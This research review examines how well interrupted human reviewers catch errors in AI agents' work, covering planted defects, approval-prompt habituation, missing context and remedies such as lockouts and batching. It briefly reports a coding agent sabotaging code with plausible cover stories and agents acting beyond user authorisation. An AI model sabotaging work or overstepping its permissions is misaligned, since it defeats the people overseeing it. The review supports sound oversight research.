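The programmers recognised only 49% of the incorrect assertions (their sensitivity) and accepted 74% of the correct ones, so their false alarm rate was 26%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a threshold, c, of about 0.33. The three imaginary reviewers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, all had a d′ of at least 1.78. The programmers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions.

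A positive threshold means that the programmers leaned towards accepting assertions, but the bigger problem was that they had trouble telling correct assertions from incorrect ones. With the same d′ and no lean either way, they would still have caught only about 62% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly flagged about 38% of the correct ones.

Written explanations of the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than good ones and raised confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. A reviewer returning to an agent's work may well start with its summary to find her place quickly, and a flawed summary could lead her to a wrong judgement and make her more confident in it. However, the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may make different mistakes.

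Faults that an agent hides on purpose may be even harder to find. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitoring system displayed an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code. Minimal review of the code accounted for 67% of the failures, and plausible cover stories for 22%.

### Does spending longer prevent misses?

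In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The researchers did not set the length of any review, and finding a defect makes a task longer, so this difference does not show that short sessions, such as a six-minute review, make people miss defects.

Suppose Mira notices after five minutes that the code ignores refunds. She tells the agent, waits for a new version and tests it again, finishing after eleven minutes. Another reviewer reads the code for six minutes, sees nothing wrong and hands it over. He looked for the defect longer than she did, but her logged time is longer because it includes the work she did after finding it.

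Keyboard records show that people spent about 62% of the time without typing when they resolved a defect and about 43% when they missed it. Multiplied by the average times, these shares suggest that roughly four of the five extra minutes people spent when they resolved a defect passed without typing. The records don't show whether people spent that time reading carefully, which would support the idea that longer reviews catch more, or waiting for the agent to repair the code.

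Skill and motivation could also explain part of the difference. A programmer who knows more, or cares more about the result, may think of more cases to test and take longer to test them. Giving someone else five extra minutes wouldn't supply those ideas. Nor did the tasks that took longest have the highest success rates:

| Task | Silent defects resolved | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | 8% | 8.7 |
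| Build attendance lists | 25% | 7.3 |
| Find each machine's current status | 33% | 7.9 |
| Order a waiting list | 45% | 6.4 |
| Merge duplicate tags | 50% | 10.1 |
| Add up charges and refunds | 75% | 6.1 |

Only 11 or 12 people encountered each defect, so the percentages are rough. Still, people did best on the task that took the least time, and almost all of them missed the defect in class times despite spending nearly nine minutes on it. That code merged two classes when one ended exactly as the next began, so more testing might not have helped someone who didn't think to try back-to-back classes.

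This evidence doesn't show that short reviews are safe. A reviewer who has to stop after six minutes can't do the eleven minutes of work that Mira did, and four people recognised a silent defect but didn't manage to fix it. To find out whether lack of time causes misses, researchers would have to assign review time at random and record separately when people first noticed the defect and when they finished repairing it.

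### How long does suspicion last?

A visible failure might make people check the agent's next piece of work more carefully. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when they had completed one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly prompted closer checking and that a single success restored people's trust.

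If that is right, the order in which someone reviews several agents' work could affect how closely they check each piece. Mira might examine a diff closely after another agent's tests have failed, then check less closely after reading a sound diff.

The evidence is thin, though. The 24 cases came from 12 people and the 11 cases from only six. Each person was given the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so the comparison is between different people, and those six may have been worse at finding defects. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but that can't account for differences between the people.

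The 9.1% is also well below what we would expect if the suspicion raised by a visible failure simply faded. People who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round resolved it about 39% of the time, so detection should fall back to about that level. A correct task might make people more trusting than they were at the start, but with one success in 11, chance and individual differences are at least as plausible.

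### Checking a browser agent's answer

The three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues more closely resemble returning to finished work. In the first, 12 people ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to list tuna recipes and ten of twelve to compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets.

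The agent made small errors that had large effects. In six of the aquarium attempts, it couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which changed the price. Two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI drew attention to it and the other because they happened to be watching then.

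People can easily miss such details while looking at another task. One participant said of a trace they hadn't checked immediately that "it's hard for me to go back". But everyone ran the three tasks together, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have caught more errors by running them one at a time. Some of the wrong results also weren't missed errors, because the person saw the problem and either accepted it or failed to correct it.

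In the second study, 12 people imagined that they had asked an agent a question and were returning to its answer. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study. They checked the answers with three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification.

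The specification also took longest, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with about six and a half. Each kind of summary came with its own questions, so easier questions could explain part of the specification's advantage. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible list of steps can still contain a wrong price, which a returning reviewer who reads only the steps is unlikely to notice.

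For the final study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants checked eight answers each, four with this interface and four with a version of the original. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely, and a timer turned red after five minutes but didn't stop them. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the percentages and average ratings in the paper.

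| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. The gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms, and people recognised as many wrong answers as before. They did so about 40 seconds faster, but with so few people, the interval around that difference includes zero. They were also more confident about the errors they missed. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside requirements contributed, because a requirement got a tick whenever the agent's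 trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't.

An interface like this could let a reviewer with ten minutes between meetings check more answers. It wouldn't necessarily make each check better, and she would have less reason to doubt the ones she got wrong.

Participants in the last two studies also only imagined returning to the work. They hadn't written the request or watched the agent start, so they had no unfinished thoughts to forget and didn't know firsthand what the request was for. A real user returning to her own task might catch more errors because she knows what she wanted, or fewer because she assumes the agent understood it.

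### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Doctors face a similar task when an AI system drafts replies to patients' questions. The doctor reads the draft and decides whether to send, edit or discard it, often between other duties. In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a study that simulated this work with 20 primary care doctors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that each doctor reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained significant errors.

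One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. In a third, the AI failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. In the fourth, it treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught and corrected all four. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

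Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft without fixing the error. Editing a message is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked its medical content, just as rerunning an example was weak evidence that a programmer had tested the right requirement.

The simulation may exaggerate how readily doctors send drafts unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes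 errors and unnecessary details that give doctors more to edit. These sources don't show how many errors remain in the messages patients receive.

Biro and colleagues suggest that reading mostly sound drafts in a row may have made the doctors less vigilant. To test this, they would need to compare how often doctors miss the same error early and late in the series, or among many faulty drafts and among few. The doctors could also have missed errors because they trusted the system or lacked medical knowledge. They reviewed the drafts as a set exercise, without the calls and visits that interrupt a clinic day.

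### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have assigned people to review an agent's work with or without interruptions, or in short or long sessions, and then counted the errors they missed. This is the main gap in the evidence on fragmented review. The experiments that planted errors did not vary interruptions or session length. Pu and colleagues logged when people left a running agent, but they did not plant errors.

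*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, which varied how often people checked an agent's work. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Most runs contained one planted error. In some runs, people checked only at the end, and in others the agent also stopped at selected points for them to confirm its progress.

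Zhou and colleagues chose those points with a model of how much time each check takes and saves. An extra check takes a few seconds. If people check only at the end and find an error, they have to look back through the steps for the first mistake, explain the correction and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. The model weighs these times by the chance that each step goes wrong and picks the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time, so more reliable agents would need fewer checks. For shopping, the researchers assumed eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of success, which means only about 34% of runs would be entirely correct.

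Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but added about 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation took 38% less time because people had fewer new steps to consider. Short, frequent checks can therefore save time, at least when they come at planned points and the person has stayed with the task.

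The main results concern time and preference. Although 81% of participants agreed that the intermediate checks reduced errors, this is their opinion, not a count of missed errors. The model also assumes that people always judge correctly at a checkpoint. Once someone confirms a step, it treats every earlier step as correct and never schedules another check of them. If Mira approved the fourth step by mistake after a phone call, the schedule would not prompt her to check it again.

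There is even less evidence on session length. Kaufman and Murali limited each person to ten assertions because participants in a small pilot began to lose attention after ten. The sessions lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The loss of attention is a sensible reason to keep an experiment short, but it doesn't show how many more errors people would have missed on the eleventh or twentieth item.

A proper test would need to be much larger than most of these studies. Suppose uninterrupted reviewers resolve 40% of silent defects and interrupted ones resolve 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 350 reviewed defects in each group, assuming independent results. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 reviewed defects in total. If they had interrupted people in half of those cases, they could have reliably detected only a very large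 effect, such as a fall from 40% to about 12%.

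## Do frequent approval requests get real scrutiny?

A reviewer who is halfway through a diff can answer another agent's request to run a command in a second or two, which makes approval requests the shortest form of review. These decisions got little scrutiny in the largest test so far. Anthropic reports that 1,053 paid testers stopped a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

Mira could approve a bad request for several reasons. She may have seen so many prompts that she no longer reads them (habituation), she may still be thinking about the diff (interference), or the prompt may leave out information she needs (missing context). More rest might help with habituation, but it can't fix missing context.

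### What a prompt shows

A typical approval prompt shows the command the agent will run if approved. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give an example from Codex in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. A user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, replaced the word, and then searched the file for both the old and new words. The user had to work out from the script that only one word would change. The prompt also offered "Yes, and don't ask again" for that editing command, which would have let Codex edit other files the same way without asking.

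Short commands can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code setup.py contains. A build command may also run code from packages the program depends on. Mira needs to know which files the command will change, but the prompt shows only the command itself.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those 105, actions went ahead on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports involving both.

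These counts show how review fails but not how often, because people seldom file a public report when they refuse a bad command and nothing happens. The 80 cases of automatic approval also don't show that a prompt would have prevented the damage, since the user might have clicked "yes".

### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. The company sees the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably safe.

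The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 10 and approves the other 99%. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random approves 97%, which looks stricter, but stops on average only 0.3 of the 10 dangerous requests.

Some evidence suggests that most requests are sound. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer on its staff's Codex sessions from March 2026, using users' approvals as the comparison. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to go beyond the agent's restricted workspace. It could miss the same problems people do, so this doesn't prove that the requests were safe, but it does show that approval rates can be high without reviewer fatigue.

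Claude Code users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A user can reject a safe plan because she prefers another design.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of poor scrutiny because the right answer was known. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands.

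### Habituation

Many developers say they pay less attention as prompts become familiar. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a third (34%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, found that the requests were all similar and said, "after that, I stopped caring".

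*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and that 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. People probably overstate how carefully they read.

Habituation doesn't affect every request equally. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they hadn't expected. A developer might click through fifty requests to read files and still stop at a deletion, provided the prompt makes the deletion obvious.

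Habituation during the session can explain only a small part of the misses in Anthropic's experiment. The testers did worse after many prompts, but even early in a session they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may already have had a habit of clicking "yes" before the session, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

Yu and colleagues argue that people who review agents' pull requests become habituated, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments (a correlation of −0.56). Reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agent, they argue, would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, comments are a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers usually have to explain a request for changes but can approve without commenting, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rose even if everyone read as carefully as before.

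### Interference from the interrupted task

Answering a prompt hurts performance on the task it interrupts, and that task can also make the answer worse. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) tested this in two experiments.

In the first, 24 people learned which permissions a browser extension should never have, and had to pass a quiz on them. They then accepted or rejected warnings that listed the permissions an extension requested. Each person judged 18 warnings in each of three conditions, which came in random order. In one condition, each warning appeared while they were holding a seven-digit code in memory. In another, it appeared after they had recalled the code, and in the third there was no code.

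People answered 22.9% of warnings incorrectly when they appeared in the middle of the memory task, 8.8% when they appeared just after it and 7.4% when people had nothing else to do. Missing context can't explain the difference, because people knew the rules and the warning contained everything they needed. Habituation is also an unlikely explanation, because the order was random. Brain scans showed less activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in recalling facts, when the warning interrupted the task. Jenkins and colleagues don't separate harmful permissions that people accepted from harmless ones they rejected, so people may have been worse at telling the two apart, more or less willing to accept permissions in general, or both.

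The second experiment was closer to ordinary computer use. The 856 participants watched a short video online, described it and copied a confirmation code to another site. At one of nine moments, they saw a message from the Chrome browser with an offer to remove unwanted software.

| When the message appeared | People who ignored it |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| Waiting for a file to process | 24% |
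| After the video | 44% |
| On opening the first page | 45% |
| On moving to another website | 46% |
| While moving to close the window | 74% |
| While typing | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the code | 87% |

People counted as ignoring the message if they clicked neither of its buttons. Someone who dismissed it at once counted as having responded, so the table measures whether people responded to the message, not how well they judged it. A user can't ignore an approval request for long if the agent is waiting for an answer, so Mira is more likely to answer it badly than to leave it unanswered. The first experiment is the better guide to the risk of a bad answer. Exploratory research by Emma Williams also suggests that people are more likely to accept fraudulent computer messages when the messages interrupt a demanding memory task.

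A half-traced requirement is also harder to hold in mind than seven digits, so if Mira is still thinking about the password-reset link, she may have even less attention for the command. No comparable experiment seems to have used real approval requests from agents.

### Missing context

Some requests look harmless even to a rested, undistracted reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer can't tell from the request alone that the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows.

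Hossain and colleagues tested how much context helps by having 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four designs. The first was an ordinary prompt with a short description. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated their combined result, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The d′ and threshold columns are calculated from the reported counts.

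| Design | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | d′ | Threshold, c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| Stated result | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

With more context, people became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and they also needed less evidence to refuse. Judging requests was their only task, so interference from other work can't explain why people with the ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two designs is uncertain, because each had only 20 people and the interval around the difference includes zero. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than Mira would see in a normal week, and this may have kept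 people suspicious.

Prompts that give more context take longer to read. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. Thirty would take about 8 minutes at the speed people managed with the ordinary prompt, and almost 17 minutes at their speed with the prompt that stated the result. A developer in the study by Salerno and colleagues already complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Prompts with more context may be practical only if there are fewer of them.

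### The case for fewer prompts

Users often don't read approval prompts carefully, so showing fewer of them wouldn't necessarily reduce scrutiny. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Adding the testers' decisions would have blocked only 6 more.

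Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users weren't assigned to either group, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also sells the product it evaluated.

Some approval requests become unnecessary if people can undo the action. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and users had fewer decisions to make. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still awaiting the user's approval. People also miss many faults in a final review like this, but the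 original files stay intact until they accept the changes. Undoing a change can't reverse a password leak, so the system still asks before an agent reads sensitive files.

### The case for keeping them

The user knows things that no automatic check can find in the conversation. Wang, Li and Tian argue that instructions such as "fix this bug" leave too much unsaid for any model, however capable, to infer what the user would permit. They surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 used approval requests.

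The mistakes of Anthropic's own checker fit this argument. In an early test, Anthropic ran it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user authorised, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 actions were in the test only because an employee had refused them, so people do catch some actions of this kind. The commands planted in the experiment with paid testers were obviously dangerous, and an automatic check should do best on commands like those. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

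Cutting the number of prompts would help more if people looked more carefully at those that remained. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) partly tests whether they do. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other 7, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

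One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model approved 8 actions and left 10 to the person, including all 7 that went too far. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Case by case | Automatic handling | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
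| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The second group saw the same seven excessive actions among far fewer prompts and blocked no more of them. The third group blocked the fewest, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that came back to them. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than the case-by-case group's (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan can't say why they approved so much, but they felt no less in control than the other groups.

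Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. All 31 people in the third group who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted the call. Eighteen actions in a session of about 11 minutes are also too few to tire people as much as a working day does. Fewer prompts might still help a developer who has been clicking "yes" for months pay closer attention.

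## Which changes to tools and schedules protect review quality?

A tool can help an interrupted reviewer resume sooner without helping her find more faults. Most tests of remedies for interruption measured how quickly people resumed or how frustrated they felt. Fewer tests counted errors, and very few of those tests involved an agent's work.

### Cues for picking up where one stopped

In Altmann and Trafton's theory, a cue reminds a person of a suspended goal only if they linked the two before leaving the task. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) tested this with disk puzzles in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*. People resumed faster if they had a moment to take in visual cues before the interruption began. Changing those cues during the interruption made it harder to resume.

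An agent can change a reviewer's cues too. If it pushes a new version of a file while Mira is on the phone, the line that prompted her doubt may have moved or disappeared. A review tool could avoid this by continuing to display the version she was reading and showing later changes separately.

In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers and found that the programmers started coding within a minute in only 10% of them. Some of the delay is probably ordinary planning, but based on this result, allowing Mira two minutes each time she returns to work seems reasonable.

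In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to resume interrupted work. DeLine and Parnin then ran a laboratory experiment comparing notes alone with two automatic records of recent activity. Programmers who had either record completed their tasks successfully twice as often as those who had only notes. Both records worked about equally well, but programmers strongly preferred the one that showed snippets of code in chronological order.

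That is better evidence than a faster restart, because it concerns whether people finished the task. But those people were writing programs, and a record of activity captures less of a reviewer's work. It would show that Mira opened the fourth file and stopped at a line, but not that she was wondering about two simultaneous requests. She could even mistake "opened" for "checked".

Replaying earlier screens should help a reviewer resume a line of thought. In *Using Visual Histories to Reconstruct the Mental Context of Suspended Activities*, Rule, Tabard and Hollan gave people small pictures of their earlier desktops, and they could reconstruct in detail what they had been thinking about. The study didn't test whether people then found more faults. A recording of the whole screen may also capture passwords and private messages.

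Mira therefore needs a note of her own as well as an automatic record. A note such as "Where does this mark the link as used? Try two requests at once" takes a few seconds to type and preserves a doubt that the software can't detect. She has to write it when the doubt occurs to her, because she may not have time once the phone rings.

### Making people pause

Rushing people back to work after an interruption can lead to errors. Brumby, Cox and colleagues (2013), in *Recovering from an interruption*, interrupted people's data entry with mental arithmetic. When mistakes took longer to correct, people resumed more slowly and made fewer errors. In a second experiment, locking people out of the computer for ten seconds after each interruption significantly reduced errors on resumption by preventing hasty restarts.

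These were errors in carrying out a routine procedure, so the result applies most directly to a reviewer who resumes in the wrong place and skips a file. It is less clear whether ten seconds would help her notice a fault in the file she does read.

In *Now Check Your Input*, Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016) tested whether people catch more errors when they have to wait before confirming an entry. The idea came partly from British railways, which after a crash in 1935 introduced a device that made signalmen wind a handle for a couple of minutes before a dangerous operation. In the laboratory, 33 students copied six-digit numbers and could check each one before pressing "Confirm". In 16 of the 240 trials, the software secretly swapped two digits. Students corrected 34% of these errors when they could confirm at once, 62% when the button was locked for three seconds and 65% when it was locked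 for six.

Lockouts were much less effective outside the laboratory, probably because people at home had other things to do. Gould and colleagues recruited 202 people online and gave them lockouts of up to ten seconds. Longer lockouts still reduced missed errors, but they explained only about 3% of the variation between people, compared with 13% in the laboratory. Of the 195 people in the analysis, 91 switched to another window during a lockout at least once, for a total of 880 switches. The researchers' model predicts about two switches per person over the session with three-second lockouts and about ten with nine-second lockouts. These figures don't count phone use.

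People also found longer lockouts more frustrating, even though most agreed that checking had made them more accurate.

These results favour a delay of about three seconds before the "approve" button on an approval request becomes active. Mira would then wait a total of a minute and a half for thirty prompts. With a one-minute delay, she would probably switch to another agent's diff, just as people in the Sidecar study often left the agent's tab during waits of about that length. A delay also can't supply missing context. The students could see the correct number beside their own, but an approval prompt often leaves out what Mira needs to know.

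### Choosing when notifications arrive

An interruption should do less harm between two pieces of work than in the middle of one. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey (2010) built software that holds each notification until it detects a natural break, such as when the user finishes a line of code or adds a shape to a diagram.

Iqbal and Bailey tested a tool that holds notifications until the next break in a task. Sixteen students used it during programming or diagram tasks that lasted about two hours. Each student received 16 notifications, some immediately and some at the next break. Holding notifications delayed them by about 90 seconds on average, and it reduced frustration by 20% and the time students took to respond to them by 25%. The study didn't count mistakes. It did time how long students took to return to the main task, but the main findings don't include an improvement in that time.

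Natural breaks are hard for software to recognise. The software in this experiment found 59% of them in programming and 52% in diagram editing. Code review would probably be harder, because a reviewer types so little. If Mira stops scrolling for a minute, she may have finished a file or she may be thinking hard about it. A button marked "done with this part" would be more reliable than the software's guess.

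The students wanted notifications about their current task sooner than ones of general interest. By the same reasoning, a question about the change Mira is reviewing could appear when she finishes reading a function, while news that another agent has finished could wait until the end of the session. A request to make a payment may need to reach her immediately if the agent would otherwise go ahead without her.

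Tools can also deliver notifications in batches, so that reviewers are interrupted less often. Suppose Mira's other agents send 12 notifications an hour. If she answers each one as it arrives and needs two minutes to get back into her review each time, she loses 24 minutes an hour. With a batch every half hour, she loses four. She would save less time if some notifications already arrived close together.

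Half-hourly batches delay notifications by 15 minutes on average, and an agent that needs an answer may sit idle for that time. A batch also means switching quickly between topics, since Mira might have to answer six questions about three projects in a row. If she hurries through them to get back to her diff, she may protect the review but give worse answers.

### Protected time

Hospitals have tried harder than software companies to stop interruptions at the source. In 2017, Westbrook and colleagues published a randomised trial of a package of measures that included "do not interrupt" vests for nurses giving medicines. Pedagogy's *“Do Not Interrupt” a Strategy to Prevent Medication Errors* reports that interruptions unrelated to the medicines fell significantly. The trial was a feasibility study, and the researchers discuss a likely effect on errors but report no measurement of it. Nurses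 found the vests time-consuming, cumbersome and hot, and only 48% would support making the measures hospital policy.

Other studies found reductions in interruptions more often than reductions in errors. The review *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* describes a trial by Mortaro and colleagues in which interruptions fell from 17.3 to 9.1 per medication round. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Evidence Briefings on Interventions* (2021) reports fewer interruptions in eleven studies and fewer medication errors in five. Only two of the studies were randomised, and one of those found no significant change in interruptions or errors.

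Reducing the number of interruptions may not reduce errors if the remaining interruptions cause most of the errors. Preventing a greeting from a passing colleague will help less than preventing a question that the nurse has to think about.

The most relevant hospital experiment tried to help people cope with interruptions during a check. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, nurses in a simulated chemotherapy clinic verified the volume of medicine in a syringe, among other tasks. Before the researchers introduced countermeasures, 16 of 18 interrupted nurses made an error in this check, compared with 11 of 19 afterwards. For checks of the volume programmed into a pump, the figures were 17 of 18 and 11 of 19.

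This is direct evidence that changes to a workplace can reduce checking errors during interruptions, but more than half of the nurses still made a mistake. The two rounds involved few people, and the figures count nurses who made an error, not the share of errors they missed.

Software reviewers might protect time for review by blocking out an hour in the calendar and switching off messages. Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues rated setting aside more time among their most helpful strategies, though that extra time could still be interrupted. Radiology clinics that protected reading time had fewer unnecessary recalls but no clear gain in detection. Planned rests during long sessions reduced fatigue more clearly than they improved accuracy.

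### Smaller units of work

Work that comes in small pieces suits a schedule full of gaps. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) compared large arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks with the same work divided into independent microtasks. The divided work took longer overall, but its quality was higher and people found it easier. It also appeared to withstand interruptions better. People have little to remember when they stop between microtasks, and they can quickly redo one they left unfinished.

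Those tasks are easy to split because each transcribed line can be checked separately, but code depends on other code. If the agent's code checks a reset link in one file and marks it as used in another, each file can look sensible by itself. A reviewer who reviews the files separately may never consider that a second request could arrive between the two steps.

Smaller units separate more of these connections. If Mira divides 600 lines into three equal units and a fault depends on two lines picked at random, the two lines have a 67% chance of falling in different units. With six units, the chance is 83%. Programmers and agents tend to keep related lines together, so the chances are lower for real faults, but they still rise as the units get smaller.

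Dividing the change by requirement reduces the problem. Mira could put all the code that creates, checks and cancels a reset link in one unit, even if it comes from four files. Some faults would still span units. For example, a rule that deletes old accounts might also delete the record that a link has been used. She therefore needs to look at the whole change again after finishing the units.

### Help with reviewing an agent's finished task

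In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Trace2Flow, which turns the trace of an agent's completed task into a graph so that users can see how the parts of the work connect. Each box is a step, such as reading a file or classifying an article, and the lines show which data pass from one step to another. The user can open a box to see its inputs and outputs or run that step again.

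Twenty regular users of AI agents watched recorded runs and judged whether the agent had completed the task correctly. They always saw the prompt, a progress list and the output, and in about half of the sessions they also saw the graph. Every run contained an error by either the agent or the person who wrote the prompt.

| What went wrong | Correct verdicts without the graph | Correct verdicts with the graph |
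|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a third sheet, for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All sessions | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

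The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. One participant noticed that the book task had branches for two sheets and said, "There should be a third branch." A fictional town doesn't leave a missing branch, and the graph added little there. The duplicate reviews resemble Mira's problem because the agent carried out both steps but never connected them. The missing connection was visible in the graph, but four of six people overlooked it.

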